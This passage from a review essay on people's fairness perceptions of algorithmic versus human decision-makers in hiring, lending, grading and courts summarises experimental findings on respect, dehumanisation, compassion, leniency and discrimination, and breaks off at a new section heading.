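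Other participants had complaints that better software could address. They wanted the bank to look at the applicant's credit score or ask more questions, and one suggested that the designers "just make the algorithm more complicated". These complaints are close to Newman's account. Others reacted to the manner of the decision. One said sarcastically of an automatic refusal of a promotion, "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!", and another called the system rude. But one participant found it hard to call a computer's decision fair or unfair, since computers only do what people tell them to.

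Binns's team then ran two experiments online. In the first, 325 people in five groups judged 12 cases each, and each group saw only one kind of explanation or none. The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair people thought the process was. In the second, 65 people saw all four kinds applied to the same applicant, and the differences were clear. Case-based explanations seemed least fair, especially compared with sensitivity explanations. This fits the interviews, because telling Sarah about Claire means judging her by somebody else's accident, while a sensitivity explanation is about her own driving and shows her what she could change. But the four explanations also differed in length and format, and a borrower who gets a single refusal letter has no other explanation to compare it with.

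All the decisions in these studies came from a computer, so the studies cannot show whether people would object less to a human underwriter who used the same statistics. The questionnaire also left out questions about respect, because people in trials had found them hard to apply to a computer. As a result, the questionnaire results do not reflect the complaints about indignity that people made in interviews.

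### Respect and suspected bias

Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, did measure respect. They argue that research on automated evaluation has concentrated on whether people suspect bias and given too little attention to whether they feel disrespected. A person who knows that the same formula applies to everybody has no reason to feel singled out, but may still feel that nobody has looked at her. The team tested this in four studies of Americans, using questions from Colquitt's questionnaire. The last two columns give the effect size d, where a higher figure means a bigger advantage for the human evaluator.

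| Study | People | What they judged | Respect | Freedom from bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | Their own recent job interview, with an AI or with a person on Zoom | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 195 | The AI part or the human part of their own interview | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 403 | An imagined report on their own or somebody else's work | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 198 | An imagined review by an AI or a senior vice-president | 0.37 | 0.21 |

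The gap in respect was larger than the gap in perceived bias in every study. In Study 4, only the gap in perceived bias was small enough to be due to chance. Pooled across the studies, the effects were 0.75 for respect and 0.35 for bias.

The first two studies are valuable because participants had actually been through the interviews. In Study 1, however, nobody assigned them to an AI or a human evaluator, and the two groups differed in pay, length of interview and how often they got the job. Allowing for these differences reduced the gap in respect from 0.80 to 0.62 points on a five-point scale. Study 2 recruited people whose interview had included both kinds of evaluator and randomly chose which part they would recall. This removes differences between people and between employers, but not between the two parts of the interview, and the AI part tended to be shorter.

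Study 3 helps address a recurring question in this research, whether observers judge decisions as the people subject to them do. Half the participants imagined that the report was about them, and half that it was about an employee named Jason. The gap in respect was nearly the same, 0.98 points for themselves and 0.92 for Jason. Both groups were only imagining, but the result suggests that the gap isn't simply due to people being sensitive about themselves.

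The Chun team's main argument, based on statistical controls, is that disrespect is a more basic reaction than perceived bias. In all four studies the gap in respect remained when they held perceived bias constant. The gap in perceived bias disappeared when they held respect constant, and in Study 3 it reversed, so that among people who felt equally respected, the algorithm seemed less biased than the manager.

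That inference depends on both things being measured equally well, because a noisy measure tends to make what it measures look less important than it is. In Study 3 the reliability of the respect questions, meaning how consistently the answers agree with one another, was 0.96 out of 1, while the reliability of the bias questions was only 0.68. The reversal may partly reflect this difference. In the other studies the reliabilities were closer and respect still appeared more important, so the general pattern probably holds.

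Study 4 replaced the employee's own manager with a senior vice-president in charge of performance management, so that participants would not imagine a boss who liked them. The gap in respect was less than half the size of the gap in Study 3. The two studies also used different companies and wording, but we would expect a smaller gap if people value a human evaluator partly for knowing them. The result also supports the explanation of why Newman's university employees hardly preferred an HR team to an algorithm.

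### Feeling dehumanised at work

Organisational dehumanisation is the feeling that your employer treats you as a tool or an interchangeable part. It is the workplace version of Haslam's mechanistic dehumanisation, and researchers measure it with questions such as whether the organisation would readily replace you with a machine. Qiu, Cheng and Yi (2026), in *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees*, surveyed 223 people aged 45 and over at 12 Chinese financial firms. Participants reported how much algorithms tracked and rated their work, then a month later how dehumanised they felt, and a month after that how satisfied they were with their jobs. Those who reported more algorithmic evaluation tended to feel more dehumanised (a correlation of 0.43), and those who felt more dehumanised tended to be less satisfied (−0.51).

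These correlations do not establish cause, even with monthly intervals. A firm that treats its staff as replaceable may also be quicker to install scoring systems, and someone who already feels dehumanised may pay more attention to the scores. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed to measure dehumanisation at the start as well.

Some of the averages are also strange. Every participant worked under such a system, yet their average agreement that algorithms evaluated them was 1.95 out of 5. They rated their own initiative even lower, at 1.73, and their job satisfaction at 4.24. Some participants may have read the scale backwards, which might even reverse the result. If the averages are accurate, the employees mostly felt neither dehumanised nor unhappy.

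*Organizational dehumanization and gig workers' outcomes*, another survey from 2026, found that Chinese gig workers who felt more dehumanised were more distressed. This too is a correlation, and it links dehumanisation to distress, not to algorithms. Experiments give better evidence that software causes the reaction. Choi Sungwoo and colleagues ran three online with nearly 700 people, who imagined that an AI or a human manager was deciding on their promotion or performance review. According to HRD's *AI-driven HR decisions make employees feel dehumanised, study finds*, those who imagined the AI felt less committed to the employer and more inclined to leave and to retaliate.

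### Is the complaint about accuracy or about respect?

"You reduced me to a number" can mean "you got me wrong" or "you did not bother with me". Newman's team think that people mainly mean the first, and Chun's team the second. Better software and proof that it works should eventually satisfy people who are worried about accuracy, but a perfectly accurate program could still offend people who feel disrespected.

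Newman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test respect. They favour accuracy as the explanation partly because most of their participants were judging companies they had no connection with. On the relational account, respect should matter less to these outsiders, yet they still thought the algorithm less fair than a person. The university staff, who were judging their own organisation, reacted least strongly. That fits poorly with the relational account, although the unappealing HR team may explain it.

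Chun and colleagues compared respect with bias, but suspecting bias is different from suspecting inaccuracy, since an impartial program can still be wrong about a great many people. In Study 4 they also asked whether the evaluation "appropriately considers my individual characteristics", and the answers largely explained the gap in respect. Newman's team asked a very similar question, about whether a review would recognise the employee's qualitative attributes. They treated this belief as a judgement about information, whereas Chun's team treated it as a source of disrespect. Neither team asked people directly how accurate they thought the decision was.

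Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less willing to use healthcare from an AI than from a human and would pay less for it. They attribute this to uniqueness neglect, the worry that an AI is less able than a person to allow for one's particular characteristics and circumstances. Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, in *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, report a similar belief about algorithms used in hiring.

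In three of Longoni's experiments, participants chose between two providers after learning how well each had performed. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) pointed out in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* that people preferred the AI when it had the better record. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference, the averages ran from 4.64 to 5.97 in the AI's favour for skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants still favoured a better human more strongly than an equally superior AI. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had never claimed people always reject AI, and that resistance is one consideration people weigh against others, such as cost and performance.

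So enough accuracy can outweigh the resistance without removing it. The remaining resistance might be about respect, but it could also be a worry about accuracy that a published success rate cannot settle, because the rate describes the average patient. Someone who thinks her case is unusual can believe the figure and still expect the AI to be wrong about her. Hiring might also differ from medicine, because applicants and employers often want different things, while a patient and a doctor want the same thing.

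A better experiment would separate individual attention from its effect on accuracy. Every applicant would write a letter about their circumstances, and the software would read the letters of half of them. The experimenters would tell half of each group that reading letters makes the hiring decisions more accurate, and the other half that it makes no difference. If people care only about accuracy, they should rate the software no better for reading letters that don't improve its decisions. A higher rating in that case would be evidence that they value the attention itself.

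Another approach is to study a job where a number contains all the relevant information. If a company hires typists only on speed and errors, software that scores a typing test leaves out nothing that matters. Newman's account implies that applicants would not feel reduced to a number. If they still did, missing information could not be the reason.

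## How much does compassion matter, and can software show it?

If the warehouse applicant who nursed her father asked the company for compassion, she could mean three things. She might want a courteous reply, someone to understand why her CV has a gap, or leniency, meaning that the company bends its rule about gaps and considers her anyway. A company can offer any one of these without the others. For example, a recruiter can reject her politely without reading her explanation, or understand it and still apply the rule. Chun and colleagues' findings on respect and individual consideration concern manner and understanding, whereas leniency is different because it changes who gets the job.

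### Respect from a manager and from software

In an online experiment, 446 North American adults imagined working for a professional services firm. Each read up to three stories from a set on hiring, training, performance reviews, work allocation, promotion and dismissal. In every story, either their line manager or "an AI algorithm" had analysed four pieces of data about staff, and the news for the participant was good or bad. The researchers then asked how respectfully the decision-maker had treated them, using questions from Colquitt's questionnaire, and whether they felt like an object.

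| Average rating (1–5) | Good news, manager | Good news, AI | Bad news, manager | Bad news, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 3.88 | 3.29 | 3.06 | 2.92 |
| Trust | 3.78 | 3.31 | 2.98 | 2.72 |
| Dehumanisation | 2.53 | 3.42 | 3.05 | 3.62 |

Participants rated the manager 0.59 points more respectful than the software when the news was good. When it was bad, the gap was only 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. However, participants felt more like objects when software gave them good news than when a manager gave them bad news. People can apparently feel more dehumanised when software refuses them than when a manager does, even if they think both are about equally respectful.

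The stories did not describe anyone's manner. The manager did not apologise or offer a kind word, so the ratings reflect the manner that participants imagined. The gap might have been larger if the manager had taken trouble over a refusal.

Participants also explained their ratings in their own words, and few asked for warmth. Of their points about refusals by software, 17.8% were that it had used the wrong data or missed something relevant, and 14% were that software should not make such decisions at all. Only 7.9% were about disrespect and 4.6% about its lack of emotion. About 13% of the points about software were that it could be neither respectful nor disrespectful, compared with 2% to 3% of those about managers. One participant wrote, "The algorithm is respectful because it takes no personal traits into account."

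People may also expect more from a manager than from software. Complaints about a missing explanation made up 6.3% of the points about managers' refusals and 2.5% of those about software's. Complaints that the decision ignored someone's needs made up 5.1% and 3.0%, respectively. These shares are small, but they suggest that people hold a cold refusal against a manager partly because a manager could have done better.

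### Software that sounds compassionate

Software can now write messages that people rate as compassionate. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked people to compare replies to short accounts of happy and sad experiences. In their third experiment, trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies, and an early 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the others. The 247 participants rated GPT-4's replies 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' 3.47. GPT-4's lead was 0.83 when the researchers hid who had written each reply and about half that, 0.38, when they revealed it.

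The comparison put the volunteers at a slight disadvantage, because they normally help people by telephone and not in writing. The raters were also onlookers. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, of people who received replies about their own situations. These people felt more heard after AI-written replies than after human ones, but the difference disappeared when the replies were accurately labelled.

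In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) showed participants AI-generated messages, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Across nine studies with more than 6,000 people, participants found the messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. They also rated supposedly human messages lower if they suspected that AI had helped. Job applicants might therefore see a rejection letter as less empathic if they suspect that software wrote it, even when a recruiter has signed it.

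The penalty depends on what the message expresses. According to a summary by D3, a research institute at Harvard, the label made almost no difference when the message showed that its writer understood the situation, but it did matter when the message expressed shared feeling or a wish to help. People seem to accept that software can understand their situation but doubt that it cares about them.

Labelling text as AI-written does not always lower its ratings. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants preferred the AI's relationship advice whatever the label. However, 31% failed a check on what they remembered of the task, so many may have overlooked the label. In a second experiment, the AI label did lower ratings of quality and emotional empathy.

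People also tend to choose human compassion over AI compassion. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined painful events, such as a father's death, and picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In the first three studies, they picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies. The gap was about 0.2 points in the third, which used replies from better human writers.

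These participants saw an AI's reply only when they had asked for one, which may explain much of the AI's success. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that the AI's advantage came mainly from people who chose an AI and got one. The researchers used a language model to score the conversations for empathy and found no difference between this group and people who got an AI against their wishes, so the difference lay in how people received the replies. Job applicants rarely choose who writes to them, which is a reason to expect less from a kind automated rejection than these ratings suggest.

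The software in these experiments offered support or advice, but none of them involved a decision about the person, such as whether to give them a job or a loan. Evidence on decisions suggests that feeling understood may matter less there than in a conversation. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that Americans consider AI judges less fair than human ones. Beliefs about the accuracy of the outcome and the thoroughness of the judge explained this better than doubts about whether the judge understood the litigant's perspective.

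### Who gains from a flexible judge?

A person who expects to pass an evaluation has little need for leniency. Liu and Häubl, in *Consumer Preference for Algorithmic vs. Human Evaluation*, tested this idea in eight studies with 3,768 people, who applied for loans, rented homes, jobs, university places and tax credits, mostly in imagined scenarios. Those with a strong case favoured an algorithm more than those with a weak one did. In a game with a real bonus, 58.2% of the players who had done well chose to be judged by an algorithm, compared with 50.7% of those who had done badly.

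Liu and Häubl's explanation is that strong candidates want consistency and weak ones want flexibility. In a study of rental applications, strong applicants scored 6.00 on a scale of preference for consistency over flexibility, and weak ones 4.48. This gap accounted for about half of the difference in how much the two groups favoured the algorithm. The researchers then found that this difference shrank when they described the human as more consistent or the algorithm as more flexible.

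Some simple arithmetic explains why a weak applicant might want a human even without expecting any kindness. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 600. Software applies the cut-off exactly, but a loan officer misjudges each score by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. An applicant with a score of s then has this chance of approval:

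P = Φ((s − 600) / σ)

If σ is 20, an applicant with a score of 610 has a 69% chance of success with the officer and is certain to succeed with the software. An applicant with 590 has a 31% chance with the officer, only because the officer makes mistakes, and no chance with the software.

If the officer is also compassionate and adds 20 points for applicants who fell behind while nursing a parent, such an applicant with a score of 590 has a 69% chance of approval instead of 31%. The people with the most to lose from an impersonal rule are therefore those just below the line who have a reason that would move a sympathetic official. Someone with a score of 500 loses almost nothing, because neither the officer nor the software would approve them.

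People who need help don't necessarily need an exception to the rules. One of Liu and Häubl's studies concerned a tax credit for people struggling to pay their energy bills, so those in the greatest difficulty had the strongest claims. Strong claimants leaned towards the algorithm there too. A poor person who plainly meets the criteria for a benefit may want a rule that no official can bend.

The effect in the bonus game was also modest. Players who had done badly split almost evenly between human and algorithm, although they seemed to have a reason to choose the human. They may not have expected the human to be kind, since a person who can be merciful can also be harsh. In an economic experiment in which players contributed money to a common pot, serious rule-breakers preferred an algorithm to set their punishment when they did not know how severe it would be. Participants thought human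 and algorithmic punishments were about equally fair, except when the human chose a milder penalty, which they thought fairer.

### Do human judges show mercy?

English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, asked Americans to predict how judges would rule on limited evidence. In one version, a bus had killed a woman's dog, and there was evidence that a particular company owned the bus. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the likelihood of convicting the company at 5.30 for a computer, 4.61 for a human judge and 4.36 for themselves.

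This could mean that people expect software to be merciless, or only that they expect it to act on whatever evidence it has. To test which, English and colleagues wrote a story in which a taxi either ran a woman over or rushed her to hospital, and a human or computer judge could punish or reward the taxi company. Participants expected the computer to punish more readily than the human, by 0.88 points, and also to reward more readily, by 0.50 points. So they mostly expected the computer to act on less evidence, and partly expected it to be harsher. The experiments did not test whether people expect a computer to ignore a good excuse.

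Judges are sometimes swayed by sympathy for a defendant when software is not. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. In some versions the defendant regretted the war and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while in others he ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The experimenters considered these details legally irrelevant to the appeal.

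When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction, all the judges upheld it if the defendant was remorseless, but only 40% did if the defendant was remorseful. GPT-4o upheld it in 96% of its runs with one defendant and 100% with the other. The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a defendant who benefited from it would not have known why.

I am not very confident that this was mercy. The experimenters divided 31 judges among four versions of the case, so each of these percentages comes from a handful of people. The remorseful defendant was also a Croat and the other a Serb, so some judges may have been responding to nationality. An official with the discretion to forgive a gap in a CV can also use it to act on a prejudice.

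A later experiment suggests that flexible judges are not necessarily kind. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on a car accident dispute that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 federal judges. The judges had to choose which state's law applied. The court had put compensation for pain and suffering at $750,000, but one state capped it at $250,000 and the other had no cap. The experimenters varied which party was more sympathetic, for example by making someone a paramedic or a drug dealer.

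GPT-5 followed the law in every case and the judges did so in 52%, but the judges did not favour the sympathetic party. Some of their departures from the law may have been legitimate, because one of the two legal tests left them room for discretion. Still, someone who wanted a human judge in the hope of sympathy would have faced less predictable decisions without receiving that sympathy.

### Kind words without the power to bend

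A company can easily have its software write gentle rejections, but the kindness may seem like a trick if the software cannot change the result. Bies and Moag's business students wanted truthfulness from recruiters as well as respect, and "we care about your situation" is hard to believe from a system that took no account of it. Almost all the chatbot users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) described the chatbots' empathy as "programmed". They did not dismiss all of it, and one chose to believe in it because that was more comforting. But these users had gone to a chatbot to talk, and a rejected applicant has less reason to make that choice.

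Human officials often show no more compassion than software. The person who phones with a rejection may be reading from a script, with no more power over the result than the software has. In interviews for *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, 26 of the 36 patients and people supporting them assumed that only humans can have empathy. But the paper cites other studies in which people found chatbots more empathetic than rushed or tired doctors. The near tie in respect between managers and software that brought bad news also supports the view that humans often do no better.

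I think the reply works for manner but not fully for leniency. A clerk who cannot make an exception can usually ask someone who can, but software can do this only if the company has built a way to pass the case on. A company can also write exceptions into the software, for example by not counting months spent caring for a relative. This would give the warehouse applicant and everyone else in her position what they need, whether or not they met a kind recruiter. It would not help someone whose misfortune nobody had thought of.

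A language model could in principle read a letter about an unforeseen misfortune and take it into account. Even when Posner and Saran prompted GPT-4o to rule as federal judges do, sympathy didn't sway it as it did the judges. But the law in that case gave it no reason to be swayed, and a lender could explicitly tell its software to consider hardship.

If the rule has to stand, the work of Rubin's team suggests that an automated letter should show understanding without claiming to have feelings. It could acknowledge that the applicant spent eighteen months nursing her father, which only requires reading her form accurately. Nobody in these studies tested such a letter on people who had just been turned down. It might make things worse by showing her that the company knew about her father and rejected her anyway, when a letter that didn't mention him would have let her think it didn't know.

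## When do people prefer to be judged by software?

Impersonal treatment can protect people as well as offend them. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) made the classic case for it in his account of bureaucracy, published after his death. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes his model as a disciplined body of officials who win their posts on merit and follow impersonal rules. Weber's own text, in the "Theoretical Genealogies" part of *The Anthropology of the State*, says that officials should work by calculable rules and "without regard for persons". He thought an office worked better the more "dehumanized" it was, with officials keeping "love, hatred, and all purely personal, irrational, and emotional elements" out of their work. Haslam uses the same word for a harm to the patient or client, but Weber applies it to the office.

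Weber contrasts the official with the lord of older societies, who acted from sympathy, favour and gratitude. A lord's favourites might do very well, but everyone else depended on his mood. Equality before the law requires officials to set aside their personal likes and dislikes. A rule that takes no account of accents protects the warehouse applicant from a recruiter who dislikes hers.

Weber also noted that bureaucracy can make it harder to handle each case on its own terms, and that formal equality does little for people without property, who want the authorities to even out their chances in life. The same applicant would lose out under a rule that ignored her reason for the gap in her CV.

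Weber mentions that many people angrily rejected the idea of the judge as a machine that takes in documents and fees and puts out a verdict. He thought a thoroughly bureaucratic court would come close to this, and software can come closer. But he also expected officials to have reasons for every act that could be debated, and a higher office to hear appeals. Software that rejects people without giving a reason is impersonal, but it doesn't meet the standards of his model.

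### Impartial but unpopular

People can believe that software is more impartial than a person and still not want it to judge them. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies. At one, an experienced HR manager would decide by personal judgement, and at the other, an AI program would decide using large amounts of data. The average answer was 4.18 on a slider from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is), yet 76.7% preferred the manager.

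Participants also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job than the AI did. One explained that the AI "doesn't take into account my charm". But a manager can't improve every applicant's chances, because hiring one for her charm means rejecting another. Of the minority who chose the AI, 93% did so because they thought it was less biased.

In the second study, 369 people chose between a human and a program for four decisions: hiring, layoffs, university admission and a loan. The human now had preferences about race, gender, age or class, and participants learned that these would help them, would hurt them, or might do either. In the third study, 318 participants imagined being a retail manager who was applying for a new job and was either highly respected or looked down on in the industry. They chose whether the store's manager or an AI would interview them.

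| Study | What participants knew | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about the manager's biases | 23% |
| 2 | The human's bias would help them | 37% |
| 2 | The human's bias could help or hurt them | 63% |
| 2 | The human's bias would hurt them | 81% |
| 3 | Their industry respected them | 19% |
| 3 | Their industry looked down on them | 41% |

The second study made the program easy to choose by describing it as one that ignores demographic characteristics and assesses people only on their merits, a guarantee that no real applicant gets. It also asked which procedure people would prefer "if you wanted to secure" the job or loan, so the answers reflect what people thought would get them accepted as much as what they thought was fair. In the third study, which did not describe the AI as impartial, most people chose the manager even when their industry looked down on them.

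Self-interest does not explain all of these choices, though. If an official's bias is equally likely to raise or lower an applicant's chances by the same amount, someone who cares only about getting the job would be indifferent between the official and the program. But 63% chose the program, perhaps because they suspected the bias would probably go against them or because they disliked the risk. It is harder to explain in this way why 37% turned down an official biased in their favour. Some may have misread the question, but others probably thought it wrong to benefit from the bias.

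The third study also qualifies Liu and Häubl's finding that strong applicants lean towards algorithms more than weak ones do. When Claudy's participants were looked down on by their industry, they felt more strongly that their rivals were better qualified (3.20 out of 5, against 2.20 when the industry respected them), yet they chose the AI about twice as often. Someone with a weak case may hope that a human will bend the rules in their favour, but someone who expects contempt has reason to fear that a human will bend the rules against them.

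### Grades from a teacher or an AI

*Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* (Chai, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that students in China rated an AI as a fairer grader than a teacher. In the first of three studies, 172 undergraduates read about grades for an oral English test, performance during the term and a final paper, and rated how fair a teacher and an AI would be for each on a seven-point scale. The AI was rated 0.30 points higher for the oral test, 0.62 for term performance and 0.28 for the paper. The gap was largest for term performance, where a teacher probably has the most room for favouritism.

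In a second study of 149 students, perceived transparency seemed to explain most of the AI's lead. The students scored the AI 1.62 points higher on transparency, and once the researchers held this constant, the lead disappeared for the oral test and the term's work. For the final paper, students would have rated the teacher about half a point fairer than an equally transparent AI. (The article prints this last figure with a minus sign, which would mean the opposite, but the margin of error it gives runs from 0.17 to 0.82.)

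"Transparency" is a loose label for what the questionnaire measured, because some questions were about whether the evaluator relied on useful, sufficient and easily obtained information. A high score could therefore mean that students thought the AI knew more. Each student also rated both evaluators side by side, which may have exaggerated the difference.

The third study gives stronger evidence because it randomised whether the grade came with an explanation. Without one, the AI was rated 0.53 to 0.77 points higher than the teacher. With one, its lead was 0.03 to 0.33 points, and Chai and colleagues conclude that the difference was no longer reliable, though their statistics for the oral test suggest that a small lead may have remained there. The explanation affected ratings much more than the choice of grader did, raising the teacher's by about two points and the AI's by about one and a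 half.

These students distrusted grades given without reasons, especially when they came from a teacher, so they did not necessarily want an AI. Jones-Jang and colleagues may have found the opposite preference because their students trusted their professors more to begin with.

### People who expect prejudice

In three studies with 1,107 people, reported in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, Pethig and Krönung found that women chose to be judged by an algorithm more often when the alternative was a man than when it was a woman. The pattern also appeared in imagined decisions about hiring and career development. For career development, it depended largely on how much more objective women thought the algorithm was than the human evaluator.

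Because the algorithm stayed the same and only the evaluator's gender changed, the comparison isolates the effect of the human alternative. According to ArtsHub's *Women believe AI reduces bias in recruitment process*, women expect a worse rating from a man, but they do not have more faith in AI itself. Women in an actual hiring process have also reported less gender discrimination from AI interviewers, though that is a different kind of evidence.

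The pattern may not extend to everyone who faces prejudice. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 45% of Black Americans thought algorithms that make financial decisions were unfair, compared with 25% of white Americans. For algorithms in criminal justice, the figures were 61% and 49%. Respondents judged algorithms in general rather than choosing between an algorithm and a particular official, so the survey does not contradict the experiments with women. But it means we cannot assume that a group with good reason to distrust officials will trust software. Claudy's team left the effect of people's own race, gender and sexual orientation to later research.

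A related reason to prefer software is that losing to a person can hurt one's pride. Claudy and colleagues cite work by Granulo and others, who found that people facing the loss of their own job would rather be replaced by a robot than by another person. Being replaced by a robot probably reflects less on one's own worth. People might also prefer software for an embarrassing application, such as one that has to explain a bankruptcy or an addiction, because software has no opinion of the applicant. None of these experiments tested that, and a borrower might instead worry more about software because it keeps a record.

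### When the software discriminates

Software can be biased too. Amazon developed a CV-screening program that marked down applicants who mentioned, for example, a women's chess club. The company scrapped the program and has said it never used it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) modelled a series of experiments on this case in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*.

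In one study, 770 Americans read that a technology company had hired almost no women because either an HR specialist or an algorithm had given women lower ratings. Their outrage averaged 73 out of 100 at the specialist's actions and 61 at the algorithm's (d = 0.42). They also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. The first 240 participants had shown no reliable difference, and adding participants after an unclear result makes a false positive more likely. However, the team registered the larger sample in advance, and five further studies found the same effect, including one of 1,503 people in Britain (d = 0.26).

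Ignorance about AI does not seem to cause the gap. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, it was widest for those who said they knew most about AI. Apparent motive mattered more. In another experiment, Bigman and colleagues varied who had programmed the algorithm.

| Who discriminated against women | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|
| A human HR specialist | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a firm known for sexism | 5.83 |
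| An algorithm, with nothing said about its makers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a firm run by women and known for equal treatment | 4.96 |

The finding fits the relational account of fairness, in which people care about what a decision implies about their standing. On this account, women would see a faulty program's decision mostly as a mistake, rather than as the insult they would take from a sexist recruiter. They would also feel insulted by the program's decision if they learned that its programmers were sexist.

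An employer may not benefit much from using an algorithm. Bigman's team found that before participants heard of any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that used an algorithm than at one that used a human specialist (24 against 11). After they heard of it, outrage was 65 at the first company and 60 at the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Companies also got less praise when an algorithm improved gender equality than when a person did. But participants were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, which could matter to a victim who sues.

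At least one set of experiments contradicts the main result. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies (1,252 participants) in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so a difference between research teams probably doesn't explain the conflict. The published summary is too short to show what else differed, and I would treat the lower outrage as common but not dependable.

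The averages in Bigman's hiring experiments combine the answers of men and women, although only the women belonged to the group that lost out. IWM's *Discrimination by AI* (2024), a summary from a German research institute, reports that men and women differed in how they judged an algorithm that unfairly favoured men. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti studied members of the affected groups. In one experiment, 380 Black Americans read about an algorithm that set car insurance premiums. Their attitude to the insurer averaged 2.34 out of 7 when the algorithm disadvantaged Black customers for no stated reason, and 1.81 when it did so by using proxies, meaning facts such as a postcode that stand in for race. In another, 366 Black Americans read about a hospital chain whose facial recognition system failed Black doctors. They were less willing to recommend the chain when the cause was unrepresentative training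 data (3.24 against 4.04).

Sarial-Abi and Giannetti argue that people react worst when software seems to sort them into social groups as a prejudiced person would. Their claim is close to Bigman's result for sexist programmers, although they had no human discriminator for comparison. They also found that women were more forgiving when an algorithm relied on historical statistics about women, but that experiment is less convincing. The 422 participants had about the same opinion of the university whether its mistake had hurt or helped women, so many may not have seen it as discrimination.

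People who react mildly to a decision may still not accept it. *When fairness feels different*, from the German political foundation FES, reports that women were less likely than men to challenge algorithmic decisions that seemed unjust, even in a study where they knew it was safe to do so. An employer that judges its software's fairness by counting complaints could therefore overestimate it.

### A reason to distrust the human

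In the experiments where people prefer software, they usually have a specific reason to doubt the person who would otherwise decide. The official has declared preferences, the teacher gives no reasons, or the evaluator is a man judging a woman. The preference could instead come from what people are told about the software, since participants in Claudy's second study were promised an unbiased program. That cannot explain the result with male and female evaluators, because the software was the same throughout.

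The strong applicants in Liu and Häubl's studies fit this pattern less well, because nobody had told them that the human was prejudiced. But they could still lose out if the human judged inconsistently, which suggests that people can doubt a human judge's competence as well as their motives.

This helps explain why a general belief in AI's impartiality matters so little. In Claudy's first study, people thought the AI was more impartial but had no particular reason to suspect the HR manager, and perhaps they pictured someone who would like them. Actual applicants are usually in the same position, since recruiters seldom reveal their biases. Applicants may become suspicious only after a bad interview, when it is too late to choose a different evaluator. An employer could encourage applicants to welcome its software by publishing evidence that its own recruiters had been biased, but few employers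 would want to do that.

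## Does it matter whether the answer is yes or no?

In a 1996 review of 45 samples, ranging from litigants to employees who had kept their jobs in a round of layoffs, Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that a fair procedure usually improved people's reactions more after a bad result than after a good one. The result also mattered more to people who thought the procedure was unfair, and those who got a bad result from an unfair procedure reacted worst.

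In one of the studies, Schaubroeck and colleagues looked at a year-long pay freeze at a factory. Half the participants attended workshops where they learned that managers had considered employees' concerns and applied the freeze impartially. In this group, the people in the greatest financial difficulty trusted the company as much as everybody else. Among those who had not attended, people in greater difficulty trusted it less.

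Brockner and Wiesenfeld counted studies instead of pooling their results, because the studies measured outcomes as different as satisfaction and theft. Their review therefore gives no average effect size, and they acknowledge that a few studies found no such pattern or the opposite one. They also considered whether the pattern appeared only because winners already gave top marks, which a fairer procedure could not raise. But it also appeared where winners had plenty of room left on the scale.

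A simple equation applies the finding to software. Let O be 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one, and let P be how fair the procedure seems. A person's reaction to the company is

R = a + bO + cP − kOP

where b, c and k are positive. One extra point of perceived fairness improves the reaction by c after a bad result, but only by c − k after a good one. Now suppose that software makes the procedure seem less fair by an amount s. The company loses sc in goodwill when software rejects someone and s(c − k) when it accepts someone, so software should do the most damage when it rejects.

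This prediction assumes that software lowers perceived fairness equally after good and bad news, and that it affects people's reactions only through perceived fairness. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's studies did not test either assumption.

### Good news from an algorithm

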